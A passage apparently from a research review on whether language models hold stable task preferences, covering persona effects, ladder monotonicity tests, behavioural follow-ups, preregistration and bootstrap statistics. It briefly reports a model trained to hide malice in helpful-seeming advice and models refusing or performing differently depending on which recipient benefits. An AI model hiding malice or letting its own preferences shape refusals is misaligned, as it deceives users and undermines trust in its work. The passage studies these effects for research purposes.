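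The study then ranked 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war. The rankings from different jobs correlated at 0.96 on average. As with the 12 tasks, the overall correlation was high because of obvious differences between groups. Within each group of outcomes, the order was less stable. For the model Qwen3-30B, the rankings of outcomes about human lives correlated at only 0.42 between the two jobs that differed most.

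The study doesn't test whether the job changes what the model prefers or only what it expects the user to want. A model writing a Reddit post may choose as a Reddit user would, which would mean the job has partly changed the persona. Having no job is also a particular setting, because without one the models wrote in a formal, essay-like way and their rankings often differed more from the others than the rankings for most jobs did.

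### Personas and whose ranking it is

Gilg and colleagues measured how much a persona can change a task ranking. They gave Gemma-3-27B six persona prompts and fitted separate utility scores for each on the same 6,000 tasks. They also measured the model with no persona prompt, which they call the Assistant. Correlations between the six personas' scores and the Assistant's ranged from −0.146 to about 0.45.

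The lowest correlation with the Assistant's ranking, −0.146, came from an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. This is close to zero, so the two rankings are mostly unrelated. A complete reversal would have given −1.

By contrast, scores with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at 0.975 with scores with no prompt, on a sample of 200 tasks. Adding a persona line therefore had little effect in itself, and the large changes came from the characters the prompts described.

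Gilg and colleagues chose the personas to differ from one another, so the range from −0.146 to 0.45 doesn't describe typical prompts. The prompts also name the tasks each character likes. The mathematician, for instance, would rather solve a hard problem than write a thousand words of prose. Some of the change may therefore come from the model following the preferences stated in the prompt.

Training can have a similar effect, so obedience to a prompt can't explain every case. Gilg and colleagues also tested, without a persona prompt, versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have particular characters. The scores of a version trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's scores.

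These results mean that a model's task ranking depends on the persona it is playing. "Gemma's ranking" is shorthand for the ranking of Gemma's default assistant persona, and a company that deploys Gemma as a ruthless negotiator may get a different one. Given the link between welfare and consistent preferences, Gilg and colleagues think a persona is more likely to have welfare than a model is.

For a test on unseen tasks, the researcher should keep the persona fixed and name it in the claim. A rule that uses only a task's text can't adapt to a persona, because the text of the diabetes meal plan task is the same whether an assistant or Damien Kross reads it. A probe can adapt, since the persona changes the model's internal state. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on the Assistant and applied it to an evil persona. Its predictions for unseen tasks correlated with that persona's scores at 0.243,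 while the Assistant's own scores correlated with them at −0.146. The probe was a better predictor than the Assistant's scores for every persona, but a correlation of 0.243 is far too weak to place individual tasks in a ranking.

Fitting the probe on more personas improved its predictions for a persona left out of the fit. With 2,000 tasks in total, the average correlation rose from 0.49 with one persona in the fit to 0.71 with four. The transfer failed in the one case where Gilg and colleagues trained a persona, a sadistic one, into the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The default probe's predictions correlated with that persona's scores at −0.10. A rule that works for the default assistant may therefore stop working after further training, even if it still works when only the prompt changes.

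### Crossing tasks with formats

Comparing formats two at a time doesn't show how much of a ranking comes from the tasks and how much from the way of asking. A crossed design does. Every task appears in every format, and at least some formats are run twice with independent answers. The score of a task in one run is then

score = task + task-by-format + noise

The first term is how much the model favours the task across all formats. The task-by-format term is how much a particular format raises or lowers that task's score, for example if tasks that are easy to begin score higher in free text. Noise is the variation between repeats of the same format. A format could also raise every task's score equally, but that wouldn't affect the ranking.

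The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing that Gan and colleagues also draw on. It divides the variance of the scores among the terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance is 0.5 for tasks, 0.3 for task-by-format and 0.2 for noise. The dependability of a ranking is the share of its variance that comes from tasks. For one run in one format it is

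0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.50

If the researcher averages five formats, with one run of each, the task variance stays the same and the other two are divided by five:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.83

Repeating one format five times is much less effective, because only the noise is divided:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.04) = 0.60

| Runs | All in one format | Each in a different format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
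| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

However many times the researcher repeats a single format, its dependability can't exceed 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Two runs in the same format correlate at 0.80 because they share both the task term and the task-by-format term, while runs in different formats share only the task term and correlate at 0.50. A researcher who measured reliability in just one format would find 0.80 and miss the lower correlation between formats.

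These two correlations are also enough to estimate the variances. If the researcher rescales the scores in each run to a variance of 1, the correlation between formats is the task variance, here 0.50. The correlation within a format, here 0.80, is the sum of the task and task-by-format variances, so the difference of 0.30 is the task-by-format variance. The remaining 0.20 is noise. With more than two formats, the researcher averages the correlations of each type.

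Rescaling matters because formats can stretch the scores, as in the 12-task study. If JSON doubled every difference between tasks, the unscaled scores would show a large task-by-format variance even though the two rankings were identical. The researcher should report the spread of the scores in each format. As with correlations, the researcher should also calculate the task-by-format variance within each kind of task.

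Averaging five formats raises the dependability to 0.83 because their separate distortions partly cancel out. This figure describes how well the average would agree with the average of five other formats of the same general type. Each format on its own still has a dependability of 0.50, and a user who sees only one format gets its distortions in full. Even the average of all five would correlate with one run in a sixth format at only 0.5 / √0.6 = 0.65.

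Averaging also can't remove a distortion that all the formats share. If every format forces a choice, the average still contains the effects of forced choice. If all five formats are rewordings of one question, the task-by-format variance will be underestimated and the dependability overestimated. The average should include only changes that ought to be cosmetic. Including the evil persona would mix two characters' rankings and produce a ranking that neither character holds.

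Gan and colleagues' results support spreading questions across formats when the number of answers is limited. With 200 answers per model, using a single template gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points in the bias score, compared with 1.86 when they drew the answers at random from 360 templates. Part of the difference arises because they measured error against the average over all the templates. These included assigned roles and tones as well as rewordings, so any single template was likely to differ somewhat from that average.

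### Testing unseen tasks in an unseen format

A rule for predicting how a model ranks unseen tasks can reproduce distortions caused by the response format of the data it was fitted to. If the model chooses easy-to-begin tasks more often when it answers in free text, a rule fitted to those answers will predict high scores for unseen tasks that are easy to begin. The predictions will be correct as long as the researcher tests them in free text, but this would not show that the model favours such tasks when asked in another way.

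The variances from the worked example show how misleading this could be. The table shows how well the predictions of two ideal rules correlate with the scores from a single run on unseen tasks. One rule predicts the free-text scores exactly, apart from noise, and the other predicts only the part of each score that all formats share.

| Rule | Tested in free text | Tested in a new format |
|---|---|---|
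| Predicts the free-text scores | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Predicts the shared part | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A researcher who tested only in free text would prefer the rule that predicts the free-text scores, even though the other rule is better everywhere else. The 0.71 is also the highest correlation that could be expected in a new format from any rule fitted without it, so 0.65 would be an excellent result.

The researcher should leave one format out of the fit, just as some tasks are left out. This format should differ from the others in more than wording. If the others all ask the model to name a task, this one could ask it to start a task or to rate each task separately. The researcher must finalize the rule before the model sees any task in the format left out.

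The test should also include some of the fitted tasks in the new format. Suppose the rule's correlation on unseen tasks falls from 0.85 in the old format to 0.50 in the new one. If the fitted tasks' scores also correlate poorly between the two formats, the ranking depends on the format and no rule could have done much better. If the fitted tasks keep their order, the rule probably relies on something about the old format that doesn't carry over to unseen tasks in the new one.

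## Testing the ranking outside the original question

A language model could rank tasks consistently without the ranking affecting anything else it does. Similarly, a person who has never thought about door handles can still rank ten of them, and may give almost the same order a month later when asked in different words, but that order needn't affect which handles the person buys. Every format in the previous section asks the model to evaluate tasks, whether it answers with a letter, a rating or the start of a piece of work. A ranking that exists only when someone asks for an evaluation would therefore hold across all of them.

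Two kinds of test go beyond the original question. Researchers can add new items whose place in the ranking is predictable, such as a clearly better version of something the model has already ranked, and check whether the model puts them there. They can also measure the model's behaviour when it isn't asked to choose between the items, such as how well it writes or how often it refuses. The main studies of both kinds ranked outcomes or donation recipients instead of tasks, so their methods apply to task rankings better than their results do.

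### Seven-step ladders

A model that prefers a kayak to a bicycle should also prefer a better kayak to the same bicycle. Ajayi and colleagues based a test on this idea in June 2026, using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each suitable outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a property that makes it more or less desirable, then wrote three worse versions and three better ones. The result was a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle.

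Another model, GPT-5.5, checked 146 ladders in three ways. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better step in at least 95% of paired comparisons and put all seven steps in the intended order. It also judged whether each step changed anything besides the intended property. One hundred ladders passed all three checks, but the third was lenient. Only nine of the 146 got a clean verdict on every step in that check, and another 115 passed it with inconclusive results.

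The models under test then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, ten times in each order. Each ladder gives one curve of seven win rates per comparison statement, so 100 ladders give 3,000 curves. A curve counts as "strictly monotone" here if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, even if some win rates are equal.

Across 16 model configurations (several were the same model with reasoning on and off), an average of 59.5% of curves were strictly monotone. The best configuration reached 80.1% and the worst 10.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they could tell which steps were better.

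Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula for each ladder that predicts choices from the step number and the comparison statement. As the section on random choices reported, its AUC on held-out pairs averaged 91.8%, against 66.4% with shuffled step numbers. (AUC is the chance that a trial the ladder item won gets a higher prediction than one it lost.)

### How a predictable model can fail the ladder test

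These two results are compatible because a small dip makes a curve fail but hardly affects a prediction. Suppose a model chooses the seven steps, in order, 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20 (invented numbers). The curve fails because the fifth step won one trial fewer than the fourth. But the closest curve that never falls still accounts for 99.7% of the variation in these win rates. A formula that predicts more wins at higher steps would therefore do very well.

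Each curve also has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If each step independently had a 92% chance of not falling, 0.92⁶ = 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the observed average.

Zhou and Ackerman found almost perfect order with a more lenient measure. Some of their outcomes differed only in how many people or animals survived, such as one giraffe or 60. Within each group of such outcomes, the fitted scores correlated with the number saved at 0.9998 on average. A fitted score averages over comparisons with many other outcomes, which smooths out dips against any one of them. An increase in number is also easier to recognise as an improvement than a subtle change in a description.

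The 59.5% is therefore good evidence that single comparisons often break the expected order, but it doesn't show by how much. The supplement defines two measures that would help, but the results tables include neither. One counts falls too large to be sampling noise, and the other estimates how often noise alone would break a curve. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

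Differences between subjects are less certain still. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species were monotone, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. But the religion figure comes from a single ladder, compared with three for personal freedom and four for life and species, so one awkwardly worded step could make all 30 of its curves non-monotone.

The AUC is also weaker evidence about unseen items than it may appear. The formula was fitted on 80% of the 210 pairs for each ladder, so every step appeared in about 24 of the fitted pairs. The held-out pairs were therefore new comparisons between steps already used in fitting, so they support claim 2 from the first section. To test claim 4, a researcher could leave out every comparison involving step six or seven, fit the formula on the other five steps, and predict how often the model chooses the two missing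 steps.

### Flat curves pass too

A model can pass the monotonicity test even if its choices don't depend on the ladder step. If a model always picks the option in the same position, its win rate over both orders is 0.5 at every step, so the rate never falls.

| Simulated model | Win rates at the seven steps | Strictly monotone? | Significant rising trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.5 throughout | Always | Never |
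| Always picks the ladder item | 1 throughout | Always | Never |
| Never picks the ladder item | 0 throughout | Always | Never |
| Flips a coin for every answer | Scattered around 0.5 | About one curve in 550 | About 5% of curves |
| Prefers higher steps, with one small dip | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | No | Yes |

A comparison with coin flips would make the test look very strict, while three other choosers that ignore the ladder would score 100%.

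A model can be coherent if it always or never picks the ladder item. For example, any kayak is better than an asteroid impact, so all seven versions should win. But such a curve doesn't show whether the model can place the improved versions. A flat curve at 0.5 is harder to defend, since the same model usually prefers the top step to the bottom one when it compares them directly. One possible defence is that the options are too different to compare. Someone torn between careers in law and music may stay torn after a small rise in the lawyer's salary.

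The supplement only partly addresses this. Ajayi and colleagues pool both orders to control for position bias, but the flat curves of locked models remain in the results. They don't report how many curves are flat or how many models are locked. They do report a trend test, which a flat curve can't pass because the test checks whether the model chooses the ladder item significantly more often at higher steps.

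The top result, from Opus 4.6 with reasoning, looks much weaker on the trend test. 80.1% of its curves were monotone, but only 58.0% had a significant rising trend. At least 22.1% must therefore have been monotone without a clear rise, and between 38.1% and 58.0% passed both tests. Across the 16 configurations, the two percentages correlate at about −0.54, so models with more monotone curves tended to have fewer clear trends. Ranking models by strict monotonicity may partly favor those whose responses don't change along the ladder.

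Most of Opus 4.6's flat curves probably come from one-sided comparisons rather than position locks. With shuffled step numbers, the formula still had an AUC of about 76% for this model, the highest in the study. The comparison statement alone must therefore have predicted many choices, as it would if some statements nearly always won and others nearly always lost. The formula couldn't predict the choices of a fully locked model. Ajayi and colleagues also say win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, though they don't give the distribution.

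The high accuracy within ladders doesn't rule out locks, where position decides the choice, when ladder items are compared with outside statements. Buchanan and Foster found that position decided none of 1,260 choices in which one investment was better in every respect, but decided some choices that involved a trade-off. Comparing two steps of one ladder resembles the first kind of choice, and comparing a ladder item with an unrelated statement resembles the second.

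The same doubt applies to the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the share of curves with a clear trend. The gap between the AUC and its shuffled baseline grew from 23.9 to 26.4 points for the smallest model and from 18.4 to 22.2 for the largest, but shrank slightly for the middle one. Reasoning probably made the smallest and largest models more coherent, but by less than the monotonicity scores suggest.

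A researcher who repeats the test should report flat curves separately and keep the win rates for each order. Choosing comparison statements that the middle step beats about half the time would also help, because it leaves the curve room to rise and fall.

### A ladder made of tasks

Ajayi and colleagues left out jobs and work activities because they saw no clear direction in which these get better. A task ladder needs a property whose effect on the model's choices is already known, and tedium is a good candidate. Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures, up to 80 or 160. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones.

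From this, a researcher could predict that sorting 20 words will rank below sorting 10, sorting 40 below sorting 20, and so on. Each version would be compared with unrelated tasks that the model finds moderately appealing. The longer versions would be the unseen tasks, and the researcher would write down predictions for them before the test. A second series, made up of creative tasks of the same lengths, would show whether the model was only avoiding length. If it was, rankings in both series should drop at the same rate as the tasks get longer.

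Difficulty would be a poor scale for testing whether preference changes strictly in one direction. The Claude models that Anthropic compared favoured intermediate difficulty, so preference should rise and then fall as tasks get harder, and a strict monotonicity test would mark that expected result as a failure.

### Promising a preferred outcome

Ladders still rely on the model's choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also from June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether rankings that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices also affected the models' writing. They used the competition described in the first section, in which a sponsor would fund a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome if the model's entry won.

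Three judge models compared 8,400 pairs of entries. More than half the comparisons ended in a tie, and the entry for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the rest, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. A small effect is possible, but one larger than about four percentage points is unlikely. The high-ranked outcome showed no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and writing task, whereas urging the model to try hard produced a reliable advantage in 25 of them.

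Other cues also changed the writing. Writing from prompts that called the model "world-class" beat writing from prompts that called it "skilled" in 61.2% of comparisons. Writing from prompts that promised to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against writing from a prompt with no sponsor, so the models did respond to some outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations:

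- The promised outcomes may have been too similar in appeal. But a larger difference in utility scores didn't reliably raise the win rate. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences did have the highest rate, 57.3%, but the other nine showed no steady rise.
- The models may already have been writing as well as they could. But high-ranked outcomes did no better than a baseline prompt that urging easily beat.
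- The models may have needed time to consider the outcome. But on essays, the result was the same with reasoning on.

The model may also have ignored the promised outcome because the prompts told it not to mention the sponsor and to focus solely on the topic. This instruction can't have blocked every influence, since the harmful outcomes lowered quality in the same kind of prompt, but it may have blocked weaker ones.

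A null result here also matters less for rankings of tasks than for rankings of outcomes. A model that prefers writing metaphors to sorting words won't necessarily write a better essay so that a stranger receives some metaphors. The closest equivalent test for tasks would be to promise the model its preferred task next if it does the current one well.

### Advice, refusals and reading questions

In February 2026, Slama and colleagues published a wider range of behavioural tests on five unnamed models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They ranked 72 donation recipients from the models' pairwise choices, then tested in separate conversations whether the ranking predicted the models' behaviour. In the table, a positive correlation means the behaviour favoured higher-ranked recipients.

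| Behaviour | Correlation with the ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing less often to advise on a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the user would donate the prize | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear relation in two |
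| Refusing those reading questions less often | 0.69, 0.23 and −0.54 in three models; the other two never refused |

The donation advice barely tests the ranking outside the original question. Slama and colleagues built the ranking by asking which recipient had the most positive impact on the world, and a user who asks where to donate is asking almost the same thing. The request to divide $100,000 also told the model to give more to more useful recipients. A model could do all this by reporting consistent judgements of usefulness, without having any preference of its own.

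Refusals are better evidence because nobody asked the model to refuse. The researchers repeated each request until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. Pairs of low-ranked recipients needed even more attempts than their separate effects would predict. But low-ranked recipients may also be more controversial, and training to avoid controversy could both lower their rank and raise refusals. A researcher with ratings of how controversial each recipient is could use the partial correlation from the section on prediction to estimate how much of the link between rank and refusals remains after accounting for controversy.

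Some of the reasons models gave for refusing also varied with the recipient's rank. On the reading questions, one model cited cheating more often when the money would go to a low-ranked recipient, although the requests were otherwise the same. A researcher who read only the explanations would have missed this pattern.

The differences in accuracy were small, even with a correlation of 0.64. The model with that correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. A correlation measures how regular a relation is, and with 9,427 questions per recipient, even a tiny difference can be regular. Another model had a negative correlation that missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The correlation was negative again on a second set of questions, at −0.29, and met the threshold there.

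Slama and colleagues also gave the models 53 research questions and 16 cybersecurity challenges, which were longer and required tools. The models attempted each task five times for each of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked recipients. No model's performance differed significantly between the two groups, but these tests couldn't have detected a difference as small as the one on the reading questions. If a model solved half the tasks and all attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points for the research questions and 7 for the cybersecurity challenges.

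### Rooms full of letters

Both studies kept the work the same and changed who would benefit, but Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested something closer to a task preference in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They asked several Claude models what they would most like to talk about or work on, phrasing the question three ways and collecting 100 answers to each. They then put each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from users. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model.

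The model first visited all four rooms, then chose where to go and which letters to read. Tagliabue and Dung randomly assigned themes to rooms in each session and shuffled the letters, so a habit of visiting room 1 couldn't be mistaken for an interest in its contents. In later conditions, they added costs and rewards to test whether the model would give something up to stay with a topic.

Stated preferences correlated reliably with behaviour, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, the models answered a questionnaire on aspects of wellbeing such as autonomy and purpose in life. Rewording the questionnaire without changing its meaning generally changed their answers.

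The room experiment is better evidence than the donation advice that the ranking is linked to behaviour, because the model acts over many turns instead of answering one comparison. However, the model still chooses from listed options, and its input includes a record of its earlier moves. A model that starts in the room about its interests may stay there because it continues patterns in its own text. Researchers should therefore treat each session as one observation, however many letters the model reads.

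Wang and colleagues used a language model to derive their "leisure" questions from what models wrote when they were free to write about anything. Nearly every model ranked these questions first, which connects the ranking to behaviour that involved no choice between tasks. However, the leisure questions were synthetic, while the others came from people. Models in the same study preferred well-written questions, which may explain part of the result. Synthetic questions on ordinary subjects would be a useful comparison.

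A to-do list could combine both tests in this section for a task ranking. The researcher first scores ten unseen tasks with the frozen rule from the section on prediction. The model then gets the tasks as a list and is told that all of them need doing, with no mention of order or preference. The researcher records which tasks the model starts first, which it leaves unfinished and which it does only briefly. Models may simply start at the top, so the researcher shuffles the list between runs. The model may also do easy tasks first for practical reasons, so the analysis needs a baseline that uses only difficulty and length.

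### Two readings of a gap

If a model's choices are consistent but its other behaviour doesn't follow them, the ranking may be an artefact of the question. In that case, the model compares two things using what it has learned about what people usually describe as better, but its answer doesn't affect anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman lean towards this reading and conclude that the usual methods don't find desires of the kind that motivate living creatures.

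Alternatively, the ranking may reflect a real preference that other influences outweigh. Developers train models to help whoever is asking, and the instruction in the prompt is to write a good essay, so a preference about the sponsor's plans may have little effect on the result. A nurse may strongly prefer some patients to others and still give them all the same care. Slama and colleagues raise this possibility, as well as the possibility that rankings reflect shallow associations from training. They point out that suppressed preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models trained less strongly to be helpful.

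The evidence so far is inconclusive. Two of the models Slama and colleagues tested showed small accuracy differences, as expected if a preference were mostly outweighed, but a third showed the opposite pattern. If preferences were only partly outweighed, larger differences in utility should still have somewhat larger effects, but Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend. Completely suppressed preferences would also produce no trend, so their experiment can't distinguish complete suppression from an artefact.

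How researchers measure choices also affects the size of the gap. Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal" or "depends" to moral dilemmas, then excluded those answers from the ranking and reported their frequency separately. If a model calls most pairs equal when it can, a ranking from forced choices overstates the preferences we should expect to see in its behaviour.

### Results that would separate them

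The two readings predict different results when the pressure to be helpful changes. A researcher could repeat the writing experiment under several instructions and compare how often the entry for the high-ranked outcome wins. The figures below are invented.

| Instruction to the model | If the ranking is outweighed | If it is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| "This matters to the user, so do your best work" | 51% | 50% |
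| An ordinary request | 54% | 50% |
| "No one will read this, so write as much or as little as you like" | 62% | 50% |

If the figures rose steadily down the middle column, that would be strong evidence for the outweighed reading, provided that the model's ranking stayed the same under all three instructions. If the figure stayed near 50% even in the last row, that would support the artefact reading, but only if some other cue, such as direct urging, still improved the writing there. Otherwise the model may have stopped responding to any cue.

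A test would need about 1,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 54% from 50%, or about 2,700 pairs if ties were as common as in Zhou and Ackerman's study.

*Social Priors* varies the pressure in a way that suits tasks, using several versions of each task that differ only in who benefits. The beneficiary may be the user, someone else, the model itself or, when the result will go unread, nobody. If helpfulness hides a preference against tedious work, that preference should show more strongly when nobody needs the work done. This still measures only choices, so the researcher would also have to measure the model's effort on assigned tasks under the same descriptions.

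Comparing versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training would test the same prediction without relying on instructions. The researcher would have to fit a new ranking for each version, because the training may create the preferences as well as suppress them.

Changing the model's internal state is a more direct test. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices by pushing its activations along their probe's direction. When Gemma chose between two harmless tasks, pushing one task down was enough to decide the choice, but pushing one up had only a slight effect, perhaps because the model already favoured most such tasks. A researcher could give Gemma a single task, push that task down, and measure whether the model works less carefully or refuses more often.

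If the quality of the model's work falls much further than after an equally strong push in a random direction, the direction behind its choices also affects its work when it isn't asked to choose between tasks. If only the choices change, that model's ranking is more likely to be an artefact. Even if quality falls, researchers would still need to check what the push does, because it might make the model mistake a harmless task for a harmful one, and the model would then be avoiding harm.

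## Setting pass marks and reading mixed results

A study that runs all the checks described so far will often get mixed results. The ranking might stay much the same when the test is repeated and predict unseen tasks, but fail in a new format. Researchers have to decide which checks matter before they see the results, because afterwards they could defend almost any conclusion by choosing the checks that support it.

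### What to fix before collecting answers

Preregistration means writing down a study's hypotheses, design and analysis before it starts. It is common in medicine and psychology but rare in natural language processing (NLP). *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for adopting it. Researchers store the plan on a public site with a timestamp, follow it as closely as they can, and report any departures (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023).

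A plan for a task ranking needs at least seven entries. The study in this table is invented.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | A frozen rule predicts the scores of single unseen tasks (claim 4) |
| Kind of novelty | 240 siblings of the fitted tasks, with no new topics or sources |
| Main statistic | The correlation between predicted and measured scores after subtracting each kind's average |
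| Baselines | Length, rated difficulty and another model's ranking |
| Formats | Three wordings with letter answers for the fit; starting a task for the final test |
| Refusals | Ask once more, then count a loss for the task the model objects to; repeat the analysis without refusals |
| Pass mark | A lead of at least 0.10 over the best baseline, with a 95% interval above zero |

The plan should name one main statistic because each extra test adds another chance of a false success. If a researcher tests a rule with no real value separately on 14 topics, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one success is 51%.

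Small rules also need to be set before seeing the data. Won and colleagues didn't count a dilemma as locked when a model's answers split evenly between the two letters. Counting these ties as locked would have raised Opus 4.8's lock fraction from 0.39 to 0.44 through the API, and from 0.22 to 0.28 with reasoning. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of pushes in their main steering result after looking at the data, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task they had already used to choose the layer. They disclose both facts and call the range exploratory. The effect was large enough that neither is likely to explain it, but a smaller effect would have been in doubt.

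A plan can also cover the case where a study never reaches its main question. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of software built around a language model, lists "premise not met" as a possible result. It also rules out one conclusion if a certain pattern doesn't appear. However, only a private repository records when the plan was frozen, so outsiders can't confirm that it came before the data.

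Language models make preregistration easier to cheat, because a released model can be queried at any time. A researcher could adjust the prompts until the ranking passes and then register the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering a plan and then running it on the first eligible model released after that date. They tested this on two problems with known answers. Of the seven combinations of prompt and settings that gave a false result on the last model before registration, six did not give one on the next model. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

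The next model has its own ranking, so this protocol can test a procedure for ranking tasks but not a claim about a model already released. To test that kind of claim, a colleague can collect the unseen tasks after registration and hand them over once the rule is frozen.

### Margins instead of round numbers

Before running their writing experiment, Zhou and Ackerman checked that their fitted scores predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, and all 28 fits passed. This is a sensible check that a fit has worked, but it would be too easy as a pass mark for a preference, because a model that always answers A would score 100% if the tasks were shown in a fixed list order.

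A pass mark set at a round number can also be impossible to reach. If two runs correlate at 0.6 among tasks of the same kind, even a perfect rule should correlate with one run at only about √0.6 = 0.77, so it would usually miss a pass mark of 0.8.

Requiring a lead over a baseline avoids both problems, but the researcher still has to decide how large the lead should be. It helps to convert correlations into the share of task pairs that a rule puts in the right order. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate with the rule's predictions at r, that share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which gives 53% at a correlation of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 67% at 0.5. Ordering 60% of pairs correctly may be enough to show that a model has some order among coding tasks, but it may be useless for predicting which of two tasks the model will neglect.

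Thomas and colleagues registered some pass marks that lie within the noise. In one of their problems, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the true rate for the second day was 50%. They counted a false result whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases. A fair coin would do that about 31% of the time, and they acknowledge that a 5% significance test would need 59.

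Their success rate needs a baseline as well. They report that 73% of false results on the food logs disappeared with the next model. But of the 173 results that had a later model to compare with, only 44 reached the mark, so about 75% of next results would fall short even if one model's result had nothing to do with the next one's. The 73% is therefore not evidence that deliberate manipulation fails to transfer, though the protocol may still be a good safeguard because it should also stop lucky results.

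### How many unseen tasks

The sample size depends on the smallest correlation worth detecting. The usual calculation uses Fisher's z, which turns a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

As *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains, the z of a sample of n cases has a variance of about 1/(n − 3). For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the two-sided 5% level, the researcher needs

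n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

A within-kind correlation of 0.3 has a z of 0.310, which gives 85 tasks. *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, a hearing study, also gives 85 cases for a correlation of 0.3, 47 for 0.4 and 30 for 0.5.

That assumes the researcher can measure the tasks' scores without error. If the reliability of the held-out scores is 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to

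0.3 × √0.7 = 0.25

and the number of tasks rises to about 123. The 0.7 has to be the reliability within kinds.

Three other things raise the number:

- Subtracting the averages of ten kinds uses up nine more tasks, for a total of 132.
- If the ranking has to pass two independent tests, each with 80% power, a model with a real ranking will pass both only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each to 90% brings that to 81%, but takes 163 tasks before the adjustment for kinds.
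- Beating a baseline takes more tasks than beating zero. Suppose the rule correlates with the measured scores at 0.5, a length baseline correlates with them at 0.3, and the two sets of predictions correlate at 0.5 (invented figures). Thirty tasks are enough to show that the rule beats zero, but showing that it beats length takes about 160.

### Resampling tasks instead of comparisons

Suppose a rule predicts 70% of the 780 comparisons among 40 unseen tasks. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from 67% to 73%. But they aren't independent, because a rule that places the diabetes meal plan much too high will get many of that task's 39 comparisons wrong at once.

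Each comparison shares a task with 76 others. If the results of two comparisons that share a task have a correlation of only 0.1 (an invented figure), the variance is 1 + 76 × 0.1 = 8.6 times as large as it would be if all the comparisons were independent, and the interval runs from about 61% to 79%. The 780 comparisons then give about as much information as 91 independent ones.

*Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) handles the same problem in data on pairs of countries by treating two pairs as independent only if they have no country in common. For a task ranking, the simplest solution is a bootstrap that resamples tasks:

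1. Draw 40 tasks at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Multiply the counts for each comparison. If the meal plan comes up twice and a sorting task three times, the comparison between them counts six times.
3. Calculate the rule's lead over the best baseline on this sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

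The multiplication in step 2 comes from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), which applies it to participants and test items. For comparisons that link unseen tasks to fitted ones, the researcher draws from each group separately, a method named in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for this type of data, but this method usually makes intervals slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

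The effect of the correction varies. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research proposals, the 1,200 pairs came in groups of six, and the pairs in each group were drawn from the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged in all 10,000 samples. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for model evaluations, cites work in which accounting for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled the standard errors.

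If the claim is about new topics, the researcher should resample whole topics, because tasks on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. For example, with 1,000 tasks in 14 topics and an invented correlation of 0.05 between tasks on the same topic, the variance is about 4.5 times what it would be if the tasks were independent, so the 1,000 tasks give about as much information as 220 independent ones. Fourteen topics are also too few for a precise interval, so adding topics helps more than adding tasks to the existing ones.

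### Five invented models

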